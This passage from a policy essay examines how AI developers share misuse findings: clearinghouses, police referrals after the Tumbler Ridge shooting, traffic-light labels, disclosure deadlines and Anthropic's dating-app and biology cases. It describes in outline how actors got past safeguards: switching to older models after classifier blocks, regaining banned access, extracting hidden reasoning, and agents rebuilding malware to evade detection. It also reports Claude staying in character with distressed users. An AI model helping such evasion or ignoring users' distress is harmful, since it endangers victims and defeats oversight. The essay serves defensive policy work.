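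No AI-ISAC appears to have opened by early December 2026. The closest step was in July, when the White House said it would formally bring AI developers and essential service providers together to share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). That would cover software flaws, but not necessarily information about the people misusing AI models. In the same month, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion center. Fusion centers usually bring analysts from different agencies together to pool what they know.

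#### A clearinghouse

After interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that developers, outside testers and researchers report dangerous AI capabilities to a central coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to a lead agency, such as CISA for hacking or the health department for biological weapons. Reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because thieves could use them to build a competing model.

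Reporting to one place is easier for a developer that doesn't know which agency to call. O'Brien and colleagues worried that an AI-ISAC covering every kind of AI risk would receive too many reports to process quickly. They estimated that the narrower office they proposed would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Misuse reports could easily exceed 1,000 a year, since Anthropic's study of cyber misuse alone covered 832 banned accounts in one year. A clearinghouse for misuse would therefore have to set a reporting threshold or accept only summaries of minor cases.

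O'Brien and colleagues also consider a non-governmental coordinator like the CERT Coordination Center. It might not need new legislation, could probably hire people more easily, and might be more acceptable to foreign victims, but it couldn't order anyone to act.

#### A public-interest signal exchange

A non-profit exchange for small pieces of information would be better suited to scams and influence operations. Developers, platforms, banks and civil society groups could submit a domain, phone number or social media account for other members to check against their own records. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google and two non-profits founded in 2024 to pool information about online scams, is a possible model.

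Such an exchange could also include people who see misuse before any developer does. The research group INPACT alerted Anthropic to the Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, but it had to know whom to contact. With a wide membership, however, a scammer could join to find out which domains others had noticed, and a government could submit a dissident's accounts as "propaganda". The exchange would have to vet its members and record who submitted each item, and recipients should investigate an account before banning it.

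### Police and intelligence agencies

Police can arrest people, seize servers and legally compel other companies to hand over records. To do this, they need evidence of who the users are, and the developer must preserve its own records. Intelligence agencies may recognise a group from earlier operations, and can sometimes tell the developer which of its suspicions are right.

A government can also misuse a model, as in the Chinese police case in Anthropic's September report. Reporting that case to the local authorities would only have told the police that Anthropic had noticed them. A developer that says it informed "authorities" should at least name the country.

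#### The Tumbler Ridge case

The hardest referrals to the police concern a single user who may be about to hurt someone. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after its automated system flagged the account and human reviewers looked at it. More than seven months later, the account's owner killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Global News reported that OpenAI told the police about the account only after the shooting.

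O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that OpenAI had not made a referral because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for one. According to The Logic, The Wall Street Journal reported that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees had discussed whether to alert Canadian police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company's review team had recommended a referral to the national police (the RCMP) and that its leadership had refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested these allegations.

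O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago" to allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the same account if it found it today. If the change came before the shooting, as the letter suggests, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary didn't say whether it did. The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name was public. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

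The province says in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but it depends on what the messages contained and what the police already knew. OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history. It is also fighting the British Columbia privacy commissioner's demand for documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). Without the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the old threshold was too high or the reviewers applied it badly.

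#### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold would catch more attackers but also send the police to many more harmless people. In an invented example, a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its automated system flags 90 of them, along with about 10,000 other users (one in 10,000). Human reviewers then decide whom to refer to the police.

| Reviewers' threshold | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Attackers missed |
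|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of serious violent intent | 72 | 200 | 28 |
| A specific target and time | 20 | 10 | 80 |

With the looser rule, nearly three in four referrals concern someone harmless. Many people would accept that to stop 52 more attackers, but a mistaken referral can do serious harm. Futurism described readers' fears that armed police would arrive during a mental health crisis and make it worse. It also asked how OpenAI would deal with "swatters", who could pose as someone else and make threats to ChatGPT so that police raid that person's home. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop telling it about violent thoughts, and it would then lose the chance to direct them to help.

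Privacy advocates also object in principle. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". In the same article, Mike Zajko supported updating Canada's privacy law but warned that rules written in reaction to one horrific crime may not prevent the next. These are good arguments against a broad duty to report alarming conversations, but they are weaker against a voluntary referral when trained reviewers have read the messages and believe someone is in danger.

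Reports of child sexual abuse material already go through an intermediary, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. A similar body could help with violent messages, which are harder to assess because the same words could be fiction, anger or a plan. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a legal duty to report clear threats, with independent experts to review difficult cases. It concedes that such a law might not have settled a case like Tumbler Ridge. The experts would also have to work quickly, and they would read private conversations that the police might never need to see.

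On balance, OpenAI's looser criteria seem better than its old ones, because attackers have little reason to tell a chatbot when they plan to attack. But a developer that uses them should send the police only the relevant messages and explain its doubts. It should also publish how many people it refers and ask police how many referrals proved useful.

### Researchers and the public

Researchers can compare developers' reports, look for trends and challenge weak claims, and the public can learn to recognise scams. Both need to know how the misuse worked and how sure the developer is of its findings, but rarely need the names of victims. Public reports also reach defenders outside any information-sharing group, such as small charities and independent security researchers. A developer can give vetted researchers unpublished details, with a label that limits how widely they may share them.

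### How firm the developers' promises are

Developers have promised very little about whom they will notify. Anthropic's phrase "where appropriate" describes what it did in past cases and doesn't commit it to doing the same in future ones. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary and covers only what members choose to share. O'Leary's letter is more specific. It explains how OpenAI would treat a known case under its new criteria and promises contacts for the Canadian police. But the letter concerns violence and makes no promises to companies whose API keys are stolen.

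Developers use similar language in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions such as pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

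Some flexibility is reasonable, since a developer can't always identify a victim or contact one safely. Stolen keys are much easier to handle because the developer knows which customer owns the key and how to reach them. It could promise to notify the owner every time it confirms a theft.

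## What to publish and what to restrict

When a developer tells a customer about a stolen API key, it can include everything the customer needs, because only the customer will read the message. Attackers can read a public report as easily as defenders can. The usual argument for leaving details out of public reports has three premises:

1. Attackers read the reports.
2. Some of the details help them.
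3. Defenders lose little if the developer leaves those details out, because the details aren't much use to them or because they can get them privately.

A developer should withhold a detail if it meets all three conditions. But a case can include both details that meet them and details that don't, so the conditions rarely justify keeping a whole case secret.

### Attackers do read threat research

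The best evidence for the first premise comes from *Contagious Interview*, Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion's study of North Korean hackers who trick job seekers, mostly in the cryptocurrency industry, into installing malware. In March 2025 Validin, a company with a searchable database of internet infrastructure, published a blog post about North Korean hacking. Within about a day, the hackers began opening free Validin accounts. Validin blocked them, but they came back, so it left one account open to watch what they did.

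The hackers were searching for information about themselves. They followed a public list of North Korean indicators on the code-sharing site GitHub, and sometimes searched Validin for a new entry less than an hour after it appeared. One of them looked up a web address five minutes after it was first submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. They seem to have shared links on Slack, and they checked new servers before acquiring them, probably to avoid ones defenders had already flagged.

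Criminals read security companies' posts too. Flores, Huq and colleagues, in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, cite leaked internal chats in which members of the ransomware group Conti discussed such posts several times. There doesn't seem to be similar evidence about people who misuse AI models, but someone a developer has just banned has an obvious reason to read that developer's next report.

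### What attackers gain

Flores and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro tested whether a threat report could teach someone to write malware. They had an AI coding assistant running Claude 4 Opus try to recreate an espionage group's tools from their company's published analysis. The resulting code resembled the original tools only as far as the analysis had described them, and an expert would have had to finish it. More detailed reports produced more accurate code.

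This was an experiment by defenders, although the headline of ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* suggested that criminals were already doing it. Flores and colleagues don't describe testing the assistant without the analysis. A skilled user might have got a fairly good backdoor by asking for one in general terms, so it is hard to tell how much the analysis contributed.

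Robert McArdle, one of the researchers, told ITPro that publishers should still explain an attack and how to defend against it, but "probably don't always need to go down to the low-level code". For an AI developer, the equivalent of low-level code would be the full instructions that an attacker wrote for its agents. Anthropic mostly publishes less detail than that. It describes how the group in Changsha had agents search network appliances for flaws, but a reader would still have to build the system.

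Attackers can also learn from reports what defenders know about them. After Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators for the Chinese group APT1 in 2013, the group abandoned most of the exposed infrastructure within about three months, according to *Adversary Brains* (Evron, 2026). Defenders lost track of those servers, but the group had to replace them. Evron contrasts the servers with the group's habit of hiding commands in web page comments, which belongs near the top of the pyramid of pain, a ranking of indicators by how hard they are for attackers to change.

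The North Korean hackers changed much less. They found out which features of their websites gave them away and altered a few, but otherwise just replaced servers when hosting companies took them down. Milenkoski and colleagues suggest that replacing servers was more efficient than hiding them, and that teams competing to meet revenue quotas had little reason to coordinate a larger clean-up. The campaign was working well enough anyway, reaching at least 230 people in the first three months of 2025.

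Two groups aren't much evidence, and AI should make it easier for attackers to adapt. The Russian group GTG-20006 already had agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. But those agents were reacting to the security product and would have done the same if nobody had published anything. A banned user likewise already knows that the developer has noticed. The worry about tipping off attackers is therefore strongest when a report explains how the developer found them, or when the developer has not yet found all of their accounts.

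Detailed reports also make it easier for attackers to frame someone else. Flores and colleagues warn that an attacker can copy another group's published methods to mislead investigators, although they think this will mainly fool analysts who rely on matching techniques and indicators. Police often withhold a detail of a crime so they can recognise a false confession. A developer could similarly leave one or two of a group's distinctive habits out of its public report and share them privately with other investigators.

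### Whom private sharing leaves out

Flores and colleagues conclude that the benefits of detailed publication "significantly outweigh" the risks. They may be right, but their experiment tested only the risks, and Trend Micro publishes this kind of research itself. The third premise needs a separate argument about what defenders would lose.

If everyone who could use a detail can get it privately, publishing it only adds attackers to its readers, but many details are useful to people who can't get them privately. For example, an Iranian user, GTG-30006, built fake pages about tools for evading censorship, and the pages served malware only to visitors inside Iran. The people at risk don't belong to an ISAC, and no developer can make a sharing agreement with them. They might hear about the pages from a Persian-language news site or a digital rights group, but those organizations can only pass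 on what they know. Anthropic published indicators for this case.

Other victims in the same report were small or unlikely to have contacts at an AI company. The French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks. GTG-20006 reached hotel guests by breaking into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and also broke into a North African government's technology authority. Anthropic's private sharing of the GTG-1002 indicators in 2025 would have missed most organisations like these, and the Frontier Model Forum's channel is even narrower.

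Private channels can also leak. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that ScarCruft, another North Korean group, had targeted people who read technical threat reports, apparently to learn what defenders knew but hadn't published. If a developer emails a sensitive report to 500 trusted recipients, an attacker who compromises any one of their inboxes can read it.

Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the developer's claims. A journalist who has a list of fake news sites can look up who registered them, but one who is told only that the developer gave the list to "partners" cannot. The developer may even prefer not to be checked. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists scrutiny and reputational damage among developers' reasons for not wanting to disclose how they use their own models. A developer can easily describe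 an embarrassing detail as a sensitive one, so it should say what kinds of detail it has withheld and why. Readers can then at least judge the reason.

The third premise is usually false for domains, server addresses and the names of fake apps, which almost anyone can use. It is usually true for details that only a few companies can act on, such as a flaw in one company's product.

### Four hazards

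Developers sometimes call sensitive material an "information hazard", meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. The term covers at least four different problems in a misuse report.

| Hazard | Who can use the full details to protect people | How long the details stay dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching an attack technique | Software vendors and security companies | Until defenders can block the technique |
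| Revealing how the developer detects misuse | Other developers | As long as the detection method is in use |
| Revealing a weakness in safeguards | The developer, and others whose models share the weakness | Until developers fix it, which may take a long time |
| Spreading dangerous scientific knowledge | A small number of specialists and public authorities | Indefinitely |

**Teaching a technique.** Describing familiar methods, such as phishing, teaches attackers very little, but describing a new flaw can help them. Anthropic says the hacktivist broke into at least four websites through a "previously undocumented" flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. It describes the type of flaw in one sentence but doesn't say whether WordPress's developers knew about it or had fixed it. If they hadn't fixed it, even that sentence could show another attacker where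 to look.

**Revealing detection.** Anthropic usually says only that it built new detections around a group's "behavioral signatures", without listing them. It is occasionally more specific, as when it disclosed in one Chinese police case that two sets of accounts had used the same exit point of a commercial VPN. The users can now avoid doing that. A detection method can stop working once attackers know about it, so developers should share the details with one another and keep the public version general. However, users banned by mistake will find it harder to appeal if they don't know what caused the ban.

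**Revealing a weakness in safeguards.** Developers can usually admit that a safeguard failed without explaining how to make it fail again. Anthropic did this well when it wrote that Claude had complied with a Chinese security bureau's requests across many sessions. It was less careful in its account of distillation, where it explained how Moonshot and DeepSeek had extracted reasoning that Claude normally hides and said that it was still introducing defences against this. Other developers may need to know the method, but Anthropic could have told them through the Frontier Model Forum, which exists partly to share such weaknesses. The forum's *Progress Update* says the forum also plans to share some safety tools that are "too sensitive to release publicly".

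**Spreading dangerous science.** Nobody can withdraw a method for making a virus more dangerous once it is published, whereas a developer can fix its safeguards and a vendor can patch its software. This is the strongest case for withholding information, but Anthropic's biology cases, discussed below, show how hard it is to decide how much to withhold.

Flores and colleagues suggest that publishers test how somebody could exploit their descriptions before releasing them. AI developers are unusually well placed to do this for cyberattacks. A company's testers could give a draft report to a model without its usual safeguards and ask it to reproduce the attack, then repeat the test without the draft. If the model gets much further with the draft, the testers can remove details until the difference disappears. For biology, having specialists read the draft would be safer than having a model attempt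 the work.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

A developer that shares something privately has to tell the recipients whom they may share it with. Security teams have used the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for this since the 2000s. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard and released version 2.0 in August 2022. The definitions here come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the examples are invented.

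| Label | Who may receive the information | Example from a misuse case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals the source gives it to | The identity of a dissident whom a government is trying to trap |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People within the recipient's organisation who need it | A flaw in an app store's review process |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need it to protect themselves | Servers that a security company should block for its customers |
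| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | The methods of a gang that attacks hospitals |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The web addresses of fake dating apps |

FIRST counts AMBER+STRICT as a form of AMBER, so officially there are four labels. TLP 2.0 added the strict form and renamed TLP:WHITE as TLP:CLEAR. A recipient who wants to share something more widely than its label allows must ask the source.

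Some of the definitions behind the labels are easy to get wrong. "Clients" are people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, so a security company can pass AMBER information to its customers. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains that the customers can't pass AMBER information to the security company without permission. This can be a problem for small organisations. If a developer sends an AMBER warning to a hotel company that pays another firm to run its security, the hotel company needs the developer's permission before it can tell the only people able to deal with the problem. The developer can avoid this by adding a sentence that allows the recipient to inform its security provider, and CISA offers wording for it.

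If a developer sends AMBER information to an ISAC, the people who run the ISAC may distribute it to members. A bank that receives AMBER information directly may not forward it to other banks in the same ISAC, unless they are its clients. With AMBER+STRICT, even the people who run the ISAC must ask the developer before distributing the information. A developer that wants every bank to get a warning should therefore send it to the ISAC and avoid the strict label.

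A report marked GREEN can reach far more people than a developer expects. If the source doesn't specify a community, recipients should assume the whole cybersecurity community. That includes people like the student in the Changsha group who had interned at a security company. But it leaves out most biologists, so a developer with a warning about a biological virus would have to define a different community.

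Recipients can sometimes act on restricted information without passing it on. CISA says that a government agency may use AMBER+STRICT information to protect outside organisations, as long as it doesn't share the document with them. Similarly, a cloud company could block a malicious server for all its customers without telling them why.

TLP relies on trust because it isn't legally binding. A label doesn't override a court order or a freedom of information law. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) says the US government follows the labels because "trust in data handling is a key component of collaboration". A source that discovers a leak can stop sharing with whoever was responsible, but the information will already have spread beyond the intended recipients.

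TLP also only limits who can see the information. FIRST didn't design it to cover licensing terms, secure handling or encryption, so an AMBER label on a set of jailbreaks wouldn't stop a competitor from using them to train a better model. Developers need a contract to prevent that, like the agreement between the Frontier Model Forum's members.

### One label or several

A developer could put one label on a whole report or label each piece of information separately. CISA allows both, since authors can mark where each label begins and ends.

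A developer that puts a single label on a whole report, rather than labeling each item separately, will tend to share too little. Suppose a report on a break-in contains a malicious domain, the victim's name and an explanation of how the developer noticed the attacker. A single label has to be strict enough to protect the victim's name, so a school that could have blocked the domain in a minute doesn't learn about it.

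Charnock and colleagues reason similarly about models that developers use internally. They consider the benefits and risks of disclosing each category of information, and recommend that developers publish general summaries while giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. They also suggest releasing some information publicly after a short delay. They haven't tested this proposal, and misuse reports differ from reports on internal models because the criminals described in them might read them. But both kinds of report contain information of very different sensitivity.

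The practical objection to labeling paragraphs separately is that people make mistakes. An investigator rushing to warn twenty companies by evening may mislabel a paragraph, and a recipient may accidentally copy one it isn't allowed to share. FIRST designed TLP to be simple for people to use, and putting four labels on a page makes it harder to use.

Someone who labels each piece of information separately can also overlook what the pieces reveal together. A victim's country, its industry, the month of the attack and the number of stolen records may each be harmless, but a local journalist could probably identify the company from all four.

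The best solution is probably to label each field in the developer's own case file, then produce a separate document for each audience with one label at the top. Recipients then have only one label to follow, and the developer can share a domain without waiting for permission to share the victim's name. Somebody should read each finished document to check what it reveals as a whole. Mixed labels matter less in automated exchanges, because software can check the label on each record before passing it on.

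### How Anthropic divided up the dating app case

Anthropic divided the details of the dating app case, GTG-15001, roughly this way. Over two weeks in April 2026, the Chinese studio behind the apps used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people. It advertised the service as fully human and paid real people to handle the video calls and social media follows that Claude couldn't.

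Anthropic doesn't mention using TLP in this case. The last column shows which labels would have fitted.

| Information | Who received it | Label that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Domains, a proxy address and the address of a server on Google Cloud | The public | CLEAR |
| Two app package names and ten brand names | The public | CLEAR |
| The studio's publisher identities in the app stores | Apple and Google | AMBER+STRICT |
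| How the apps got through store review | Apple and Google in detail, the public in outline | AMBER+STRICT for the details |
| How the studio used other companies' AI models | Those companies in detail, the public without their names | AMBER+STRICT for the details |

The brand names may be the most useful part of the public list. A network team can block a domain, but someone who has spent money on one of these apps is much more likely to recognise its name than its domain. The list is incomplete because Anthropic knew some of the apps only by internal numbers.

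Keeping the details of store review private made sense, because only the companies that run app stores can fix their review processes, and until they do, other scammers could copy the studio's methods. Even so, the outline in the public report is fairly specific, and Anthropic could have shortened it without making the case harder to understand.

The decision to withhold the studio's publisher names is harder to defend in the long run. Anthropic says it limited the public list to infrastructure that it thought the operators controlled and that would be useful to the community. The publisher names would be useful too, at least to smaller app stores and to users wondering about the studio's next app. Apple and Google needed time to find related apps before the studio abandoned its accounts. Once they had removed the apps, there was less reason to keep the names private, unless the studio had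 registered with a stolen identity.

The other AI companies also needed different information than the public did. The studio used a small model from another provider to suggest replies for its paid workers, and an image-editing model to make profile pictures. Each provider could look for the studio's accounts on its own service, while the public only needed to know that the studio had combined several models.

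In its account, Anthropic doesn't name the outside payment processors that handled some of the apps' payments, or say whether it contacted them. The processors might have been able to freeze the studio's money or refund users.

Users' conversations with the personas shouldn't go to any of these recipients. Some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character. Anthropic reported this in one sentence without quoting anyone, which was enough to show the harm and its model's failure to respond to it.

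### Five cases in biology

The biology section of the September report is a harder case because the users were working scientists and most of what they did had a plausible medical purpose. Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them. It also says it withheld "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved".

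That last statement doesn't quite match the text, which names a virus or group of viruses in three of the five cases. Anthropic probably meant that it left out the strains, genes and laboratory methods.

| Case | What Anthropic named | How Claude was involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, planned for a military institute | Anthropic's classifier blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research papers or similar material |
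| 2 | Research on how H5 avian influenza adapts to mammals | Mostly data analysis, study planning and help with writing, on older models |
| 3 | Research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| 4 | A catalogue of venom molecules, mainly for developing painkillers | Helped build the catalogue and a system for designing new molecules |
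| 5 | The redesign of several toxins, with no toxin named | Helped with the research and with progress reports |

#### Who heard about them

Anthropic identifies whom it informed only in the chikungunya case, where it says it told "affected AI labs and government authorities". It also worked with partners to take down the networks that gave the researchers access to Claude. For the other four cases, it describes bans and improved safeguards, but the report makes only a general statement about sharing intelligence "where appropriate".

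The AI labs in the chikungunya case needed to know. The researchers were using a platform that served dozens of life scientists and sent a competitor's model requests that Claude was likely to refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and the research continued. The competitor could therefore see work that Anthropic had blocked, and a warning could help it decide whether to block the work too.

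It is less clear which governments could help. If a state is funding the research, telling that state achieves nothing, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to follow up a tip. Health and intelligence agencies in other countries are probably the most useful recipients, because they could combine the information with what they already know about the laboratory. They would need the names that Anthropic rightly kept from the public.

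In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity expert David Stiefel welcomed the disclosure. He argued that debates about AI and biology too often rely on hypothetical cases, and that Anthropic had provided evidence of what people were actually trying to do. He also stressed that the same research can serve good and bad ends. He was most encouraged that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the misuse. The chikungunya case is less encouraging, because the operator came back so quickly.

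#### Whether naming the research is a hazard

Even a warning that a line of research is dangerous can attract people who want to misuse it. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had only become aware of biological weapons because its enemies repeatedly said they were easy to make. A developer's report can add to such a warning by revealing that a state-backed laboratory considers the work worth doing.

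How much this matters depends on what is already public. Scientists have argued openly since 2011 about making avian influenza spread between mammals. That year, a US advisory board asked two journals to remove key details from papers on the subject. It wanted only people who needed the full papers to receive them. Experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could set up a system for such limited sharing quickly. The board changed its mind after the scientists revised their papers, and both appeared in 2012. Anthropic's avian influenza case is far less detailed than those papers, so naming the virus probably gave nobody a new idea.

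The chikungunya case is more questionable. People have discussed that virus much less as a possible weapon, and Anthropic also explained why an attacker might want to release it. Government specialists may want that explanation, but public readers could have understood the case without it.

Leaving out details also makes it harder for readers to judge the danger. In the orthopoxvirus case, Anthropic gave enough detail for a biologist to see that the proposed experiment would weaken a virus, which makes it less alarming than the mention of smallpox suggests. In the toxin case, Anthropic gave too little detail for outside specialists to judge how dangerous the work was. Anthropic treats it as significant that this researcher told Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports. But Anthropic also kept it vague, for good reasons, so readers have to take its word that the researcher's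 vagueness was different.

The biology section also explains which kinds of research Anthropic's classifiers tend to block, which they allow by design, and which older models the influenza researcher used instead. These details may be more useful to someone with bad intentions than the names of the viruses. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to discuss them, because it was arguing for vetted access. But it could have made the same argument by saying publicly that its classifiers don't cover some risky research, and sharing the details only with other developers and government experts.

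Naming the viruses may also put the scientists at risk. Few military institutes do this kind of work on chikungunya, and a virologist who knows the field might be able to guess which one Anthropic meant. If so, withholding the institute's name protected the researchers less than Anthropic intended. An outside biologist could have checked the draft for this problem and for anything that would help someone repeat the work.

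## When to disclose

A developer can safely publish some withheld details later, for example once a vendor has patched a flaw or an app store has removed a scammer's apps. Other details, such as the servers and domains attackers use, become less useful while the developer waits, because attackers replace them. People who find software flaws have argued about the same trade-off for decades and have mostly settled it by setting disclosure deadlines.

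### Deadlines for software flaws

Since October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has had a policy of publishing security flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and later publication if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC says 45 days is already tough for a large organisation. But it won't wait indefinitely for a patch because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible process often publish flaws themselves to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC tells vendors, trusted experts and any critical infrastructure sites it thinks are at risk before it tells the public.

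Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Project Zero (2019) explained that attackers may already have found the same flaw, and that a deadline gives vendors a reason to hurry. In 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the patch. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, Project Zero would publish the details on day 77. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, Project Zero published anyway. For flaws that attackers were already using, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

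In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early notice. It would publish the vendor's name, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. A chip maker's patch has to pass through phone manufacturers before it reaches users, and Willis (2025) hoped that early notice would prompt those manufacturers to ask for patches sooner. He said the notices wouldn't help attackers because they contained no technical details.

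Each organisation sets these deadlines itself. The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories but doesn't set a number of days.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

A year later, Willis's assurance looked less reliable. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a programmer whose AI agents had found an unpatched flaw when he knew only "roughly what it was about". Project Zero's notices contain even less, since they name only the product, but an attacker with enough computing power could use each notice to decide where to look.

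Project Zero replaced the 90+30 policy on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. It now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whatever the vendor has done. This period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

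The table shows when the details would appear for a vendor that patches on day 20, 47 or 83.

| Patch | Old 90+30 policy | Now | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

For now, a vendor that patches before day 60 gets more secrecy than it did under the old policy, unless it asks Project Zero to publish sooner. Pressure on vendors will come later. They had warned Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they knew they would miss.

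Three days later, Anthropic shortened its deadlines for flaws it reports to others. For reports from 1 January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. The limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days. Anthropic says different people increasingly use AI to find the same flaw, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months.

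The two companies disagree about what to do after the patch. Anthropic will still hold back full technical details for 30 days, a delay Silvanovich would consider nearly useless. The attack Google described in November supports Silvanovich's view, because an AI system worked out flaws from newly released patches. Less capable attackers may still need the details, though, so Anthropic's delay probably does a little good. The companies also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline for fixing it. Anthropic gives vendors longer for minor flaws, while Silvanovich points out that attackers are no less likely to find minor flaws than serious ones.

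### The PHP embargo

PHP is the programming language behind some 70% of websites. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a flaw that let an outsider run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Two weeks later the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it. This fits Anthropic's argument about rediscovery, although Calif and OpenAI were both examining PHP that summer and may have used the same models. PHP's developers had seen the first signs of the flaw in 2024, but couldn't agree on a fix and didn't know how anyone would exploit it.

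Everyone involved agreed to keep quiet until 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October, the identification numbers of this flaw and a related one began circulating online. PHP released its patches about 23 hours later.

People still dispute who was responsible for breaking the embargo on the PHP flaws. The PHP Foundation blamed Chainguard, a software supplier that had shipped fixes to its customers early, according to Gooding's *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (2026). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks had justified the early release, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports didn't hold up. A forum user also broke the embargo by accident, unaware of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo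 comes clean*. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). If Amazon was right, at least one attacker knew about the problem while the embargo still held.

Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. InfoQ described website operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether they had installed it. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity by attackers followed soon after the release. But by the end of the month, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that a wave of mass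 hacks had largely been averted. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The small number of hacks can't settle that question, because the shutdowns may have prevented more.

PHP took 71 days to patch the flaw after Calif reported it. CERT/CC's usual deadline would have expired on 25 September and Anthropic's new one on 10 September, both well before PHP had a fix to release. A shorter deadline might have produced a faster patch, but the foundation says the flaw was its security staff's top priority from 11 August and that they eventually worked around the clock.

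An AI developer that privately warns twenty companies about a misuse case is running an embargo too, and it should expect a leak. PHP could respond within a day because its patches were almost ready. The developer should have a short public version ready when it sends the first private warning, with instructions that a non-specialist can follow. A leak could also do more damage in a misuse case, since it may reach the people the developer is investigating while they are still inside a victim's network.

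### Why one deadline doesn't work for misuse

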